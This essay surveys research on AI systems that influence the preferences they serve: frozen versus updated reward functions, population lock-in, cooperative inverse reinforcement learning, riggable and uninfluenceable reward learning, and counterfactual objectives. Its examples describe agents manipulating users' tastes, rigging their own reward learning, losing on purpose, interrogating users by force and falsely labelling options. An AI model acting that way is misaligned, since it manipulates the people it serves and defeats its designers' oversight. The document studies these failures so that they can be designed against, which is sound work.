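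One remedy is to collect fresh ratings every month and retrain the model. This helps if the person has changed for reasons outside the system's control. If Charlie recovers with a friend's help, his next ratings will show it. Retraining doesn't help if the system has kept the person as they were, because the new ratings will repeat the old ones. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designer consulted him again, he would ask for more conspiracy content.

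Carroll and colleagues also worked out the best policies for an agent that re-fixes the person's evaluation at every step, which amounts to continuous retraining. This agent does nothing to natural Bob and exposes influenced Bob to more conspiracy content. It leaves tired Diana on the couch and nudges energized Diana to exercise. In all four cases, the person stays in the state the agent found them in.

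Retraining can also give a system the same incentive as the gridworld agent that walks around the user. If the system plans for its next update, it has a reason to ensure the next ratings agree with its present model. If it ignores the update, it lacks this reason, though its ordinary service may still keep the person's preferences from changing.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar loop across whole populations. Chatbots learn from people, people adopt some of what chatbots tell them, and developers train the next chatbots on what those people say. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade, and examines it with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

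In the model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and consults the chatbot, which combines the beliefs of all the users. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own beliefs twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the group converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the group has probability 0 of converging on the truth and becomes confident in a false value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't by itself guarantee lock-in.

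In the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. In every round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, that presented the group's own views as expertise. Another model scored their opinions from 0 to 1, and on all four questions the scores converged near one of the extremes. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her ideals by not stepping down, the group started in two camps and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but a language model told to trust an authority may be far more suggestible than a person.

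The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study could test three dates when a newer model version replaced an older one, and on the main measure the trend in variety turned downward at all three. The researchers then examined the most active 1% of users, controlling for the user's identity and other factors. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

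Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and other changes on the same dates could explain some of it. Because developers kept updating the models studied, the evidence bears more on retraining than on frozen preferences. The downward turns somewhat support the worry that retraining doesn't break the loop, but a population's messages can become less varied without any individual keeping their old preferences. A direct test would randomly assign people to a frozen or regularly retrained assistant and follow their preferences for months.

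### Influence that a frozen evaluation still rewards

Evaluating outcomes with a person's initial reward function doesn't always leave that person unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He has never pursued poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to.

Ambitious Derek scores the poet's life highest, so an assistant that maximizes his evaluation pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Once he is living that life, Derek scores it at −10 per step. After 100 steps his scores total −1,000, even though the assistant has done as well as possible by the evaluation it was given. Carroll and colleagues point out that the penalty could be any size, because nothing in the objective limits how unhappy he may become.

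Re-fixing the evaluation at every step would help Derek, but only after the assistant had harmed him. The assistant would push him into poetry, find that he now dislikes it, and stop. If giving up poetry revived his ambition, the assistant would start pushing again. It could foresee his unhappiness and would still go ahead, because it scores each plan by Derek's evaluation at the time, when he doesn't mind being unhappy.

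With clickbait, freezing the initial reward function does worse than scoring each moment by the user's evaluation at the time. Under moment-by-moment scoring, a recommender that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, because clickbait loses the user's trust and so lowers later scores. Freezing scores every step by the original, trusting user's evaluation, so the lost trust never affects the total, and the best policy is to keep serving clickbait.

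Freezing the initial reward function removes the incentive to make users easier to please, but an assistant can still gain by changing what they want if this changes what they do. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. Under his initial reward function, this result gets 0, the score for meeting his original target exactly. But he is now anxious and still short of his new target, and he scores it at −5.

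Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but an assistant that needs people to act can often get results by changing what they want. The gridworld agent had no such option because its reward function was private, whereas a person's evaluative state guides what they eat, buy and say. The other assumptions are doubtful for people too. Someone who stops liking a job after a month may have learned something about it, so the change of mind is informative. People also care about what they will value later. If a religious woman's initial evaluation includes a wish to keep her faith, an assistant that serves that evaluation has a direct reason to protect her from doubt.

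Unlike the man's anxiety about water, Derek's aversion to poetry is a side effect of the outcome that ambitious Derek rates highest. The assistant would score equally well under the frozen evaluation if he loved poetry. Freezing his evaluation is equivalent to calculating the reward as if he stayed at θ_0, which is a special case of the path-specific objectives proposed in 2022. But this calculation does nothing to keep the actual Derek at θ_0.

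### Whether past preferences bind

Someone could defend Derek's assistant by saying that he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. This defence assumes that his earlier wish should govern his later life, which is most plausible when a person has asked someone to uphold the wish. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems, telling her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. An assistant that uses her initial evaluation gains nothing by making her content with a bad diet, and it refuses the order.

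Alice foresaw the later request and decided in advance how her assistant should treat it. People have made no such decision about most of the preferences a model learns. For example, a man who orders pizza every Friday in spring has not asked anyone to keep bringing it in autumn.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed whether people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A woman who wants to go swimming tonight usually wants this only if she will still feel like swimming then. Other desires are unconditional, such as a young man's wish to be a poet whatever he may want later. Parfit asked whether such a man would have to try to write poems after losing the desire, and he expected most people to say no. He treated desires based on value judgments separately, because a person who now rejects the judgment has a further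 reason to disregard the desire.

A designer could ask users which of their desires are conditional and write the conditions into the reward function, so that the assistant earns reward for arranging a swim only if the user still wants one. But the reward then depends on the user's later desires, which the assistant can influence. It could earn more by keeping the user enthusiastic about swims that are easy to arrange, so the condition brings back the kind of incentive that freezing the reward function was meant to remove.

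Another of Parfit's cases seems to support Alice's instruction. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that without his ideals he would no longer be the same man. When he does ask, years later, she may well feel that she owes it to the young man he once was to refuse.

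This argument is weaker for Alice than it first appears. If losing her ideals makes her something like a different person, then the earlier Alice was deciding what somebody else may eat. The nobleman's promise also protected the peasants, whereas Alice's instruction mainly concerns her own health. Her instruction is easier to defend if she remains the same person throughout and was planning her own life, but then she can presumably change the plan.

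Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), takes a middle position. He argues that a decision should maximize a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose a designer applied a simple version of this to Bob, with weight w on his initial, natural evaluation and 1 − w on his evaluation at each step. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, each further exposure scores −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w, compared with 10 a step for leaving him alone from the start. Over a long enough period, exposure scores higher in total whenever w is below 0.45, and this threshold would rise if the influenced Bob rated the content more highly.

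A designer could also honour Alice's instruction without fixing the rest of her preferences. The assistant would treat the instruction as binding only on food, and only for a period she chose at the start. She could decide then how to end it early, for instance by repeating the request after a day's wait or by getting her doctor's agreement.

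## Learning processes the agent cannot steer, 2016 to 2020

Freezing the initial reward function also preserves its mistakes. In the gridworld, neither agent that planned with its present reward function had a reason to seek out the user who could correct it. A designer can instead hold the learning process fixed and let the agent update its view of what the user wants as evidence comes in. The difficulty is stopping the agent from steering that view towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

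### The user's reward function as a fact to be learned

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot. The reward function has a fixed parameter θ. Only the human knows θ at the start, but both players know the prior probability of each value. At every step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions. The robot should learn to satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee.

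In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If every value of θ is equally likely, a robot that hasn't watched the human should make 50 of each, which is worth 50, because 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average. If the human makes two paperclips because θ is above ½, the robot's estimate of θ rises to ¾, and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average. If she makes two staples because θ is below ½, 90 staples are worth the same. Watching the human therefore raises the average value of what the robot makes by 17.5, and none of this gain comes from changing what she wants.

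The human has a reason to teach as well. If θ is 0.51, making two paperclips earns her 1.02 and making one of each earns her 1. But after seeing two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, which are worth only 45.9 to her. If both players understand one of each to mean that she has almost no preference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting as if no robot were watching is not, in general, the human's best strategy.

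Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The agent tries to maximize the user's actual reward function, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. By definition, the agent's actions can't change that function, but they can still influence the evidence. Under three assumptions, every causal path from the evidence to a reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the evidence is useful only for choosing those actions well, and the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An agent that bribed the user to praise rocks would gain nothing, because it would know that the bribe had caused the praise.

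In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds and collects them. It would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable. It also has an advantage over an agent that ignores its change of aim, because it can plan for several reward functions while it is uncertain, which may make it more careful about side effects.

The three assumptions made for the gridworld agents also apply here, with the user's data in place of the reward function. One assumption is that the data are private and so affect the world only through the agent. This fails in the office-supplies game, because the human's two items are real paperclips or staples as well as evidence about θ. When a person's choices directly affect the world, an agent may have an incentive to influence them for the sake of those effects.

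### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

Some learning processes do not infer a fixed fact. For example, a designer might tell an agent to assign equal probability to two reward functions at first, then adopt whichever one the programmer names. This resembles Bayesian learning, but the agent may be able to influence the programmer's answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave two conditions for deciding whether such a process is safe from steering.

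In their model, the agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. The history h_m records the first m actions and observations, so h_n is the complete history. An environment μ determines the probability of each observation, and the agent's prior ξ gives the probability of each environment. Once the history is complete, a learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h_n, ρ) to each reward function R. The reward function the agent ends up with then scores the whole history.

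The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ)

for every reward function and every complete history. The environment settles which reward function is right, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Let e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R be the average reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history h_m, the sum

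Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. What the agent observes may still change its conclusion, but no choice of actions shifts the conclusion it should expect. If some choice does, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the second gives Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) e_η(μ), where e_η(μ) is the average reward function that η assigns to μ. This sum does not depend on the policy. This is the property of Bayesian learning that, before seeing evidence, a person can't expect it to move their belief in a particular direction.

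Consistent updating doesn't stop an agent from choosing its own reward function. *Reward function learning the learning process* describes an agent that can pull either of two levers, each of which settles its final reward function. If the agent has decided which lever to pull, it can be certain from the start which function it will end up with. Its beliefs then never change in a predictable direction, but only because it has chosen its own reward function. The post therefore requires an unriggable process to be both Bayesian and independent of the agent's policy.

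### A child asks a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who is deciding between banking and medicine. The child's only action is to choose which parent to ask, and it adopts that parent's answer as its reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. Whether the child can steer this process depends on what it believes about the parents.

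| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

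If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either one reveals it.

If the parents answer independently, the child still can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but no fact about the parents settles the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain of banking, and asking the father would make the child certain of medicine, in each case without knowing what the other parent would have said. A rule based on facts alone would therefore have to assign both careers to the same case. No rule can do that, so the process is influenceable.

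If the child knows that the parents differ, and how, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues note that such incentives arise easily. Their example is an algorithm meant to ask a user for a secret password. It is indirectly rewarded when the user enters the right password, so it has a reason to give the password away.

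### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent that can't shift the average conclusion may still be able to undermine the process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and gets 1 if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games against this opponent, swapping raises its expected reward from about ½ to nearly 1.

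*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes another problem with the weaker condition. When the real learning process is slow or incomplete, an agent may settle its preferences at random. Suppose the child's parents are away and it considers two reward functions equally likely, one favouring each career. Banking is worth 10 under the first and nothing under the second, so choosing it now has an expected reward of 5. The other career is worth 1 under the second function. If the child can toss a coin to adopt one of the functions and then pursue the career it favours, its expected reward is (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. The coin favours neither career, so the child hasn't rigged the process, but it has learned nothing about what its parents want.

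Learning processes that are unriggable but influenceable also tend to become riggable when the agent receives new information. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a robot in the child's position finds a parent's diary before asking. Suppose the diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" from ½ to ¾ but leaves the father's at ½. The robot can now make banking more likely by asking the mother, so a process that includes the diary is riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would have changed both chances equally.

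### When the two conditions coincide

Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 is a partial converse. If a process ρ is unriggable under a prior ξ, then there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, with its own prior over a possibly larger set of environments, that matches the original in the probability of every observation and in the average reward function after every history. An agent's expected reward depends only on those two things, so the best policy is also the same.

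For independent parents, one way to build such a process is to assign these reward functions to the four possible cases, where R_B is the banker function and R_D the doctor function:

- both say "banker": 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D
- both say "doctor": 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B
- they differ: 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. Averaging the first and third functions gives R_B, as in the original process. The facts now determine the reward function, but the function in the first case penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

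Sometimes the equivalent process needs environments that can't exist. Suppose the parents write their answers down, the child chooses one to follow, and both answers are then revealed. The child then knows which case it is in, so averaging over the unseen answer no longer works. The proof adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Their effects on the probabilities cancel out, so the child's observations are as likely as before. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version, in which a ghost with its own view of the robot's career possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The ghost's opinion is a fact beyond the robot's control, and the robot can't distinguish this situation from having two independent parents.

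The uninfluenceable equivalent of an unriggable process keeps any bad behaviour the original produces. The chess process is unriggable, so it has such an equivalent, in which a hidden fact determines whether the agent should want white or black to win. If white should win, the coin lands heads when the agent does nothing and tails when it takes the swapping action. If black should win, the results are reversed. The agent sees the same odds as before, and its reward function now depends only on the hidden fact. Its best policy is still to take the swapping action and lose on purpose, because the action always puts it on the side that should lose.

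So a designer can't prove a learning process safe by finding a set of imagined environments that makes it uninfluenceable. The prior must include only environments the agent could really be in, which rules out one where a coin responds to a chess player's plans.

Algebra alone can also make a learning process unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues show how to correct a riggable process step by step so that no action changes the average conclusion. Suppose the child can either commit to banking or ask a parent who is equally likely to give either answer. If committing to banking is the baseline, the corrected process responds to "banker" with 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D and to "doctor" with an even mixture of the two functions. The average is R_B, the same as for committing to banking. But a child told to become a doctor now gets more reward for becoming a banker, since becoming a banker earns half of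 10 and becoming a doctor earns half of 1.

### Giving up reward under every reward function

A riggable process can also lead an agent to act in a way that lowers its reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banking reward function, compared with 1 under the medical one if it asks the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever reward function is right, because it avoids the penalty.

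Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every outcome it can lead to scores lower than every outcome of the other, under every reward function the learning process could produce. They prove that an agent's best policy never does this if the process is unriggable. They also prove, in Theorem 7, that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling changes which reward functions the process's answers stand for, in a way that preserves weighted averages, but leaves the process itself unchanged.

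The proof constructs the relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelled functions score the actions as follows.

| Action | Score by the function expected after a | Score by the function expected after a′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 |
| a′ | 2 | 0 |

Both functions score a′ one point higher than a. But if the agent takes a, the function in the first column applies and the agent gets 1. If it takes a′, the function in the second column applies and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore takes a.

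The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable process will behave this badly. The relabelled functions may be ones that no designer would ever use, and the child loses nothing by asking its mother if that takes no extra effort. But the theorem does mean that no one can vouch for a riggable process without checking the particular reward functions it might produce. This matters most when people add new reward functions later, because a process that behaved well with the old ones might not with the new.

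### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is an even mixture of the two.

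The agents were trained by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The standard agent used the process just described. The comparison agent treated the answer the mother would give as correct, whether or not it asked her. This rule came from a construction that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The true rewards below also treat the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knows | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Comparison agent, true reward |
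|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The parents answer independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but not on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the comparison agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent knows what the mother will say, but its learning process counts her answer only if the agent has heard it. So it walks to her and back before collecting the money, which takes five turns. The four extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions.

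When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. An answer would leave it with the doctor reward function and a reward of less than 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions, goes straight for the money and credits itself with 4.9, which is half of 10 minus a 0.1 penalty for the turn. The true reward is just the penalty, -0.1. The parents' agreement doesn't stop the agent from steering the learning process here, because the agent already knows what they will say and can benefit by not asking.

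With independent parents, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability. The mother would have disagreed half the time, and the agent then earns −0.3 by her standard, so its true average is only 2.45. The comparison agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

In the experiments, Q-learning finds these policies, at least on a small grid with 36 combinations of position and belief. The sizes of the losses depend partly on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would lose nothing in the third set-up. In the first, it would earn −0.5, because it would have collected money when it should have fetched the stethoscope. Both "do what the mother says" and "do what the father says" are uninfluenceable rules, and the condition gives no reason to prefer either.

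### What has to be right in advance

A direct learner needs a prior over reward functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence if a given reward function is the true one. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn the likelihood from its own data, because it never observes the user's reward function. The designer has to supply it. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so better actions are more likely, and a higher β means the person chooses them more reliably. Evidence the agent has tampered with may not fit this model.

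Suppose a learner assumes that Bob's reward function never changes and that his choices follow the Boltzmann model. It shows him some conspiracy content, and he asks for more. Natural Bob rates the content at −100 and would almost never ask for it, so the learner concludes that Bob has liked it all along. Under a better likelihood, which allowed for the effect of the exposure, his request would be very weak evidence of that. The learner is trying to find out what Bob likes, not to change him, but its wrong likelihood leads it to serve him the content anyway.

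Later research has tried to make the likelihood fit real people better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning which actions bring reward, instead of assuming that the person already acts almost optimally. An observer sees only the person's actions and circumstances, and has to infer the reward function at each step. This could keep an assistant from mistaking a beginner's errors for preferences, but it doesn't help with Bob, whose reward function itself changes.

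*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach, influencing people so that their answers fit the designer's model. In one experiment, this raised agreement with a model based on total reward from 54.8% to 65.2% of preferences. For a model based on regret (how far behaviour falls short of the best available), agreement was 69.9% without the influence and 68.7% with it. The experiments used a known reward function, so the researchers could check the answers against it. With a real user's preferences, it would be harder to tell whether a designer had made the answers clearer or had changed what the user wanted.

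A wrong likelihood can also lead an agent to dismiss a valid correction. If an assistant's model treats messages sent after midnight as careless, the assistant will discount a sincere change of instructions sent at one in the morning. Repeating the message may not help if the model also treats repetition as a sign of tiredness.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence whether and how they modify it. The designer therefore has to settle much in advance, including what the terms in the rule mean. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of asking and of parents, or an agent might be able to satisfy the rule with a recording or a paid actor. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and amend.

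Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with the design that ignores changes to its own aim. The agent plans for what it may learn about the user's reward function, but it is indifferent to changes in how it learns. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch the agent to a process that always returns the current reward function. This looks like the most practical way to let the user amend the learning process, though the agent would be equally indifferent to accidental changes.

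### Seeking information by harsh means

Neither condition restricts how the agent obtains its evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about their preferences. A direct learner counts the user's suffering against the interrogation if it expects the user to mind. But the suffering counts only once, and the information may be useful for years. In the office-supplies game, learning from the human was worth 17.5 to the robot in a single round. If θ stayed the same and the robot kept producing supplies, by the sixth round the total gain would outweigh an interrogation that the human rated at −100.

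Milder methods raise the same concern. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) extends inverse reinforcement learning to a learner that interacts with the person it is learning from, and proves that ideal environments for learning the person's reward function exist. A learner that can shape a person's circumstances then has a reason to choose them for what the person's reactions will reveal, and the person may not prefer those circumstances.

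Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found cases in which the best assistant has to interfere with what the human sees. In one, a woman is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the ordinary ones. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine and uses her choice to decide how to schedule a later job for her.

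This assistant has exactly the same reward function as the human and doesn't want to change it. It interferes because she picks the option she likes best, and the assistant couldn't learn what it needs to know from her choice between the real options. Emmons and colleagues prove that it has no need to interfere if the two can exchange messages without limit or penalty. They also observe that asking before every decision would be cumbersome, so some incentive to interfere may remain in practice. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A user who doesn't know the policy could reasonably call the false label deceptive.

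In another of their examples, the user's choices have consequences of their own. The user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she often errs when the difference is only 1. With the summary, she always treats the choice as 4 against 0, and the expected result is about 3.93, compared with 3.86 with the manual. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. It aims to improve her choice, and would have this aim even if it already knew everything about her preferences.

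### Which fact to learn

A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* suggested that researchers optimistic about learning human values, such as Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, might reply that the initial state should obviously determine what the process learns. It does in the cooperative game, because θ is fixed before the first move. This answer is sound for a person whose preferences stay the same, and it applies to many everyday tasks, where an assistant is unlikely to change what its user wants.

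When preferences do change, someone has to choose which of them θ stands for. Suppose a system scores the whole period by the reward function Bob has at the end. Constant exposure then earns 100 a step, including the first, and inaction earns 10. This is worse than scoring each step by Bob's state at the time, which made exposure the better policy only from three steps on. Unriggability correctly rules this process out because it is riggable. But an uninfluenceable process could learn what Bob wanted at the start, what an informed Bob would want, or what he would have come to want without the system. Learning what he wanted at the start would bring back lock-in.

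*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead accepts that systems will shape what people want. Its target is the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, which the system can only estimate. To limit manipulation and lock-in, it adds meta-preferences, which are constraints on the policies the system may use to pursue that estimate. Bob could, for instance, rule out policies that work by giving him false beliefs but still let the system introduce him to new music. This would permit changes of taste that a strict reading of his initial preferences forbids. But if the system keeps learning the constraints from Bob, it may be able to influence them too, so at least that part of the learning process would still have to be unriggable.

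## Preferences as they would have been without the agent, 2017 to 2022

An agent can't change what would have happened if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate how to use this fact with a reward function written on paper and placed in an envelope.

A designer could tell a new agent to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change the past, so this standard is fixed, but it misses anything the writer has realized since. The designer could instead specify the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now. This would include the writer's second thoughts, but the agent could replace the writer's reward function with its own. A third option is to specify the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if the agent had never been turned on. The agent could still swap the paper,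 but its own version would not be evidence of what the writer would otherwise have written.

The third instruction lets the standard change as the writer does, without letting the agent control it. The drawback is that once the agent is running, nobody can observe what the writer would have written without the agent, so the agent has to work it out.

### Averaging over a default policy

Armstrong proposed this method in 2017, and the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues shows how to apply it to any learning process. The designer first chooses a default policy π, a fixed way of behaving that nobody has optimized. The original process ρ gives a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h_n. The construction replaces it with a rule η_π that depends only on the environment μ:

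P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ).

The rule averages what the original process would have learned from each history that the default policy could produce in μ, weighting each result by the probability of its history. The formula does not include the policy the agent actually follows.

The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, so it weights the rule's results by how likely each environment is given its real history. Its actions affect what it learns about μ but not what η_π assigns to μ. The new process is therefore uninfluenceable, even if the agent could have influenced the original one.

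In the example of the child whose parents give independent answers about a career, suppose the default policy is to toss a coin to decide which parent to ask. If both parents would say "banker", η_π gives the banker function a probability of 1. If they would disagree, it gives each function a probability of ½. The real child asks the mother, who says "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the probability of the banker function is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or ¾. Under the original process it would have been 1, whatever the father thought.

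The default policy also determines whose opinion counts. In the gridworld from the previous section, the comparison agent treated the mother's answer as correct because its default policy was to walk east, where the mother was. If its default policy had been to walk west, the agent would have used the same formula but treated the father's answer as correct.

### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design, which they call a counterfactual reward function. The agent considers two copies of the world. In the real one, it chooses the actions. In the other, a fixed safe policy chooses them, and the user updates the reward function in response to that policy. The agent then scores real events with the reward function from the other copy, so it maximizes

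Σ_t R(S_t; Θ̃_t),

where S_t is the real state of the world at step t and Θ̃_t stands for the reward parameters at step t in the copy run by the safe policy.

In the causal influence diagram, arrows lead from the agent's actions to the real states and the real reward parameters, but none lead to the counterfactual copy. The real reward parameters are no longer used for scoring and matter only as evidence about their counterfactual counterparts, which the agent can't observe. Under the same three assumptions as before, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence its real reward function is to make it more informative about what it would have been under the safe policy. As with a direct learner, this result doesn't rule out the agent seeking that information by harsh means.

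In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. They assume that the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user updates the reward function. The agent can then predict that, under the safe policy, the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, and it optimizes that function.

The result depends heavily on the safe policy. If the safe policy were to stand still, which sounds like the most cautious default, the agent would never reach the user, and the user would never correct the function. The counterfactual function would keep the designer's error of rewarding rocks. The agent would then deliver both rocks for a true reward of −2 per step, the same as the agent that walked around the user to avoid correction.

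The design does have an advantage over direct learning, because the designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood. A counterfactual agent predicts the user's updates, which it can observe. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to predict them if the updates have stable causes that work the same way in both copies of the world. This would help with Bob, whose request for conspiracy content misled the direct learner. A counterfactual agent has to estimate whether he would have made the request without being exposed first, and data on people who were never exposed could show that he would not.

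### Scoring by natural drift

The envelope and the grid both involve a reward function that somebody writes down. A person's preferences also change when nobody is recording them, and a reference point for an assistant has to deal with those changes too. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Natural drift is then the probability distribution over the evaluative states the person would pass through under that policy. The objective based on it is

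max_π E_π[Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})].

Actual events are scored using the states the person might have been in at step t if the system had not acted, with each state's evaluation weighted by that state's probability. Since the system can't change those probabilities, it has no reason to make the person easier to please.

This objective avoids one form of lock-in. Charlie's initial evaluation indefinitely rewarded his therapy chatbot for encouraging his unhealthy patterns of thought. Under natural drift, that reward stops when he would have begun to question those patterns by himself.

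The result for Bob depends on his initial state. If he starts in his natural state, he would stay there under inaction, so every exposure to conspiracy content scores −100 and the system leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to his natural state after one step. The system therefore uses his influenced evaluation for the first step, which gives 100 for exposure and −100 for inaction, and his natural evaluation for all later steps. The best policy is to show him conspiracy content once more and then stop, whereas a system that used his initial evaluation throughout would keep showing it forever.

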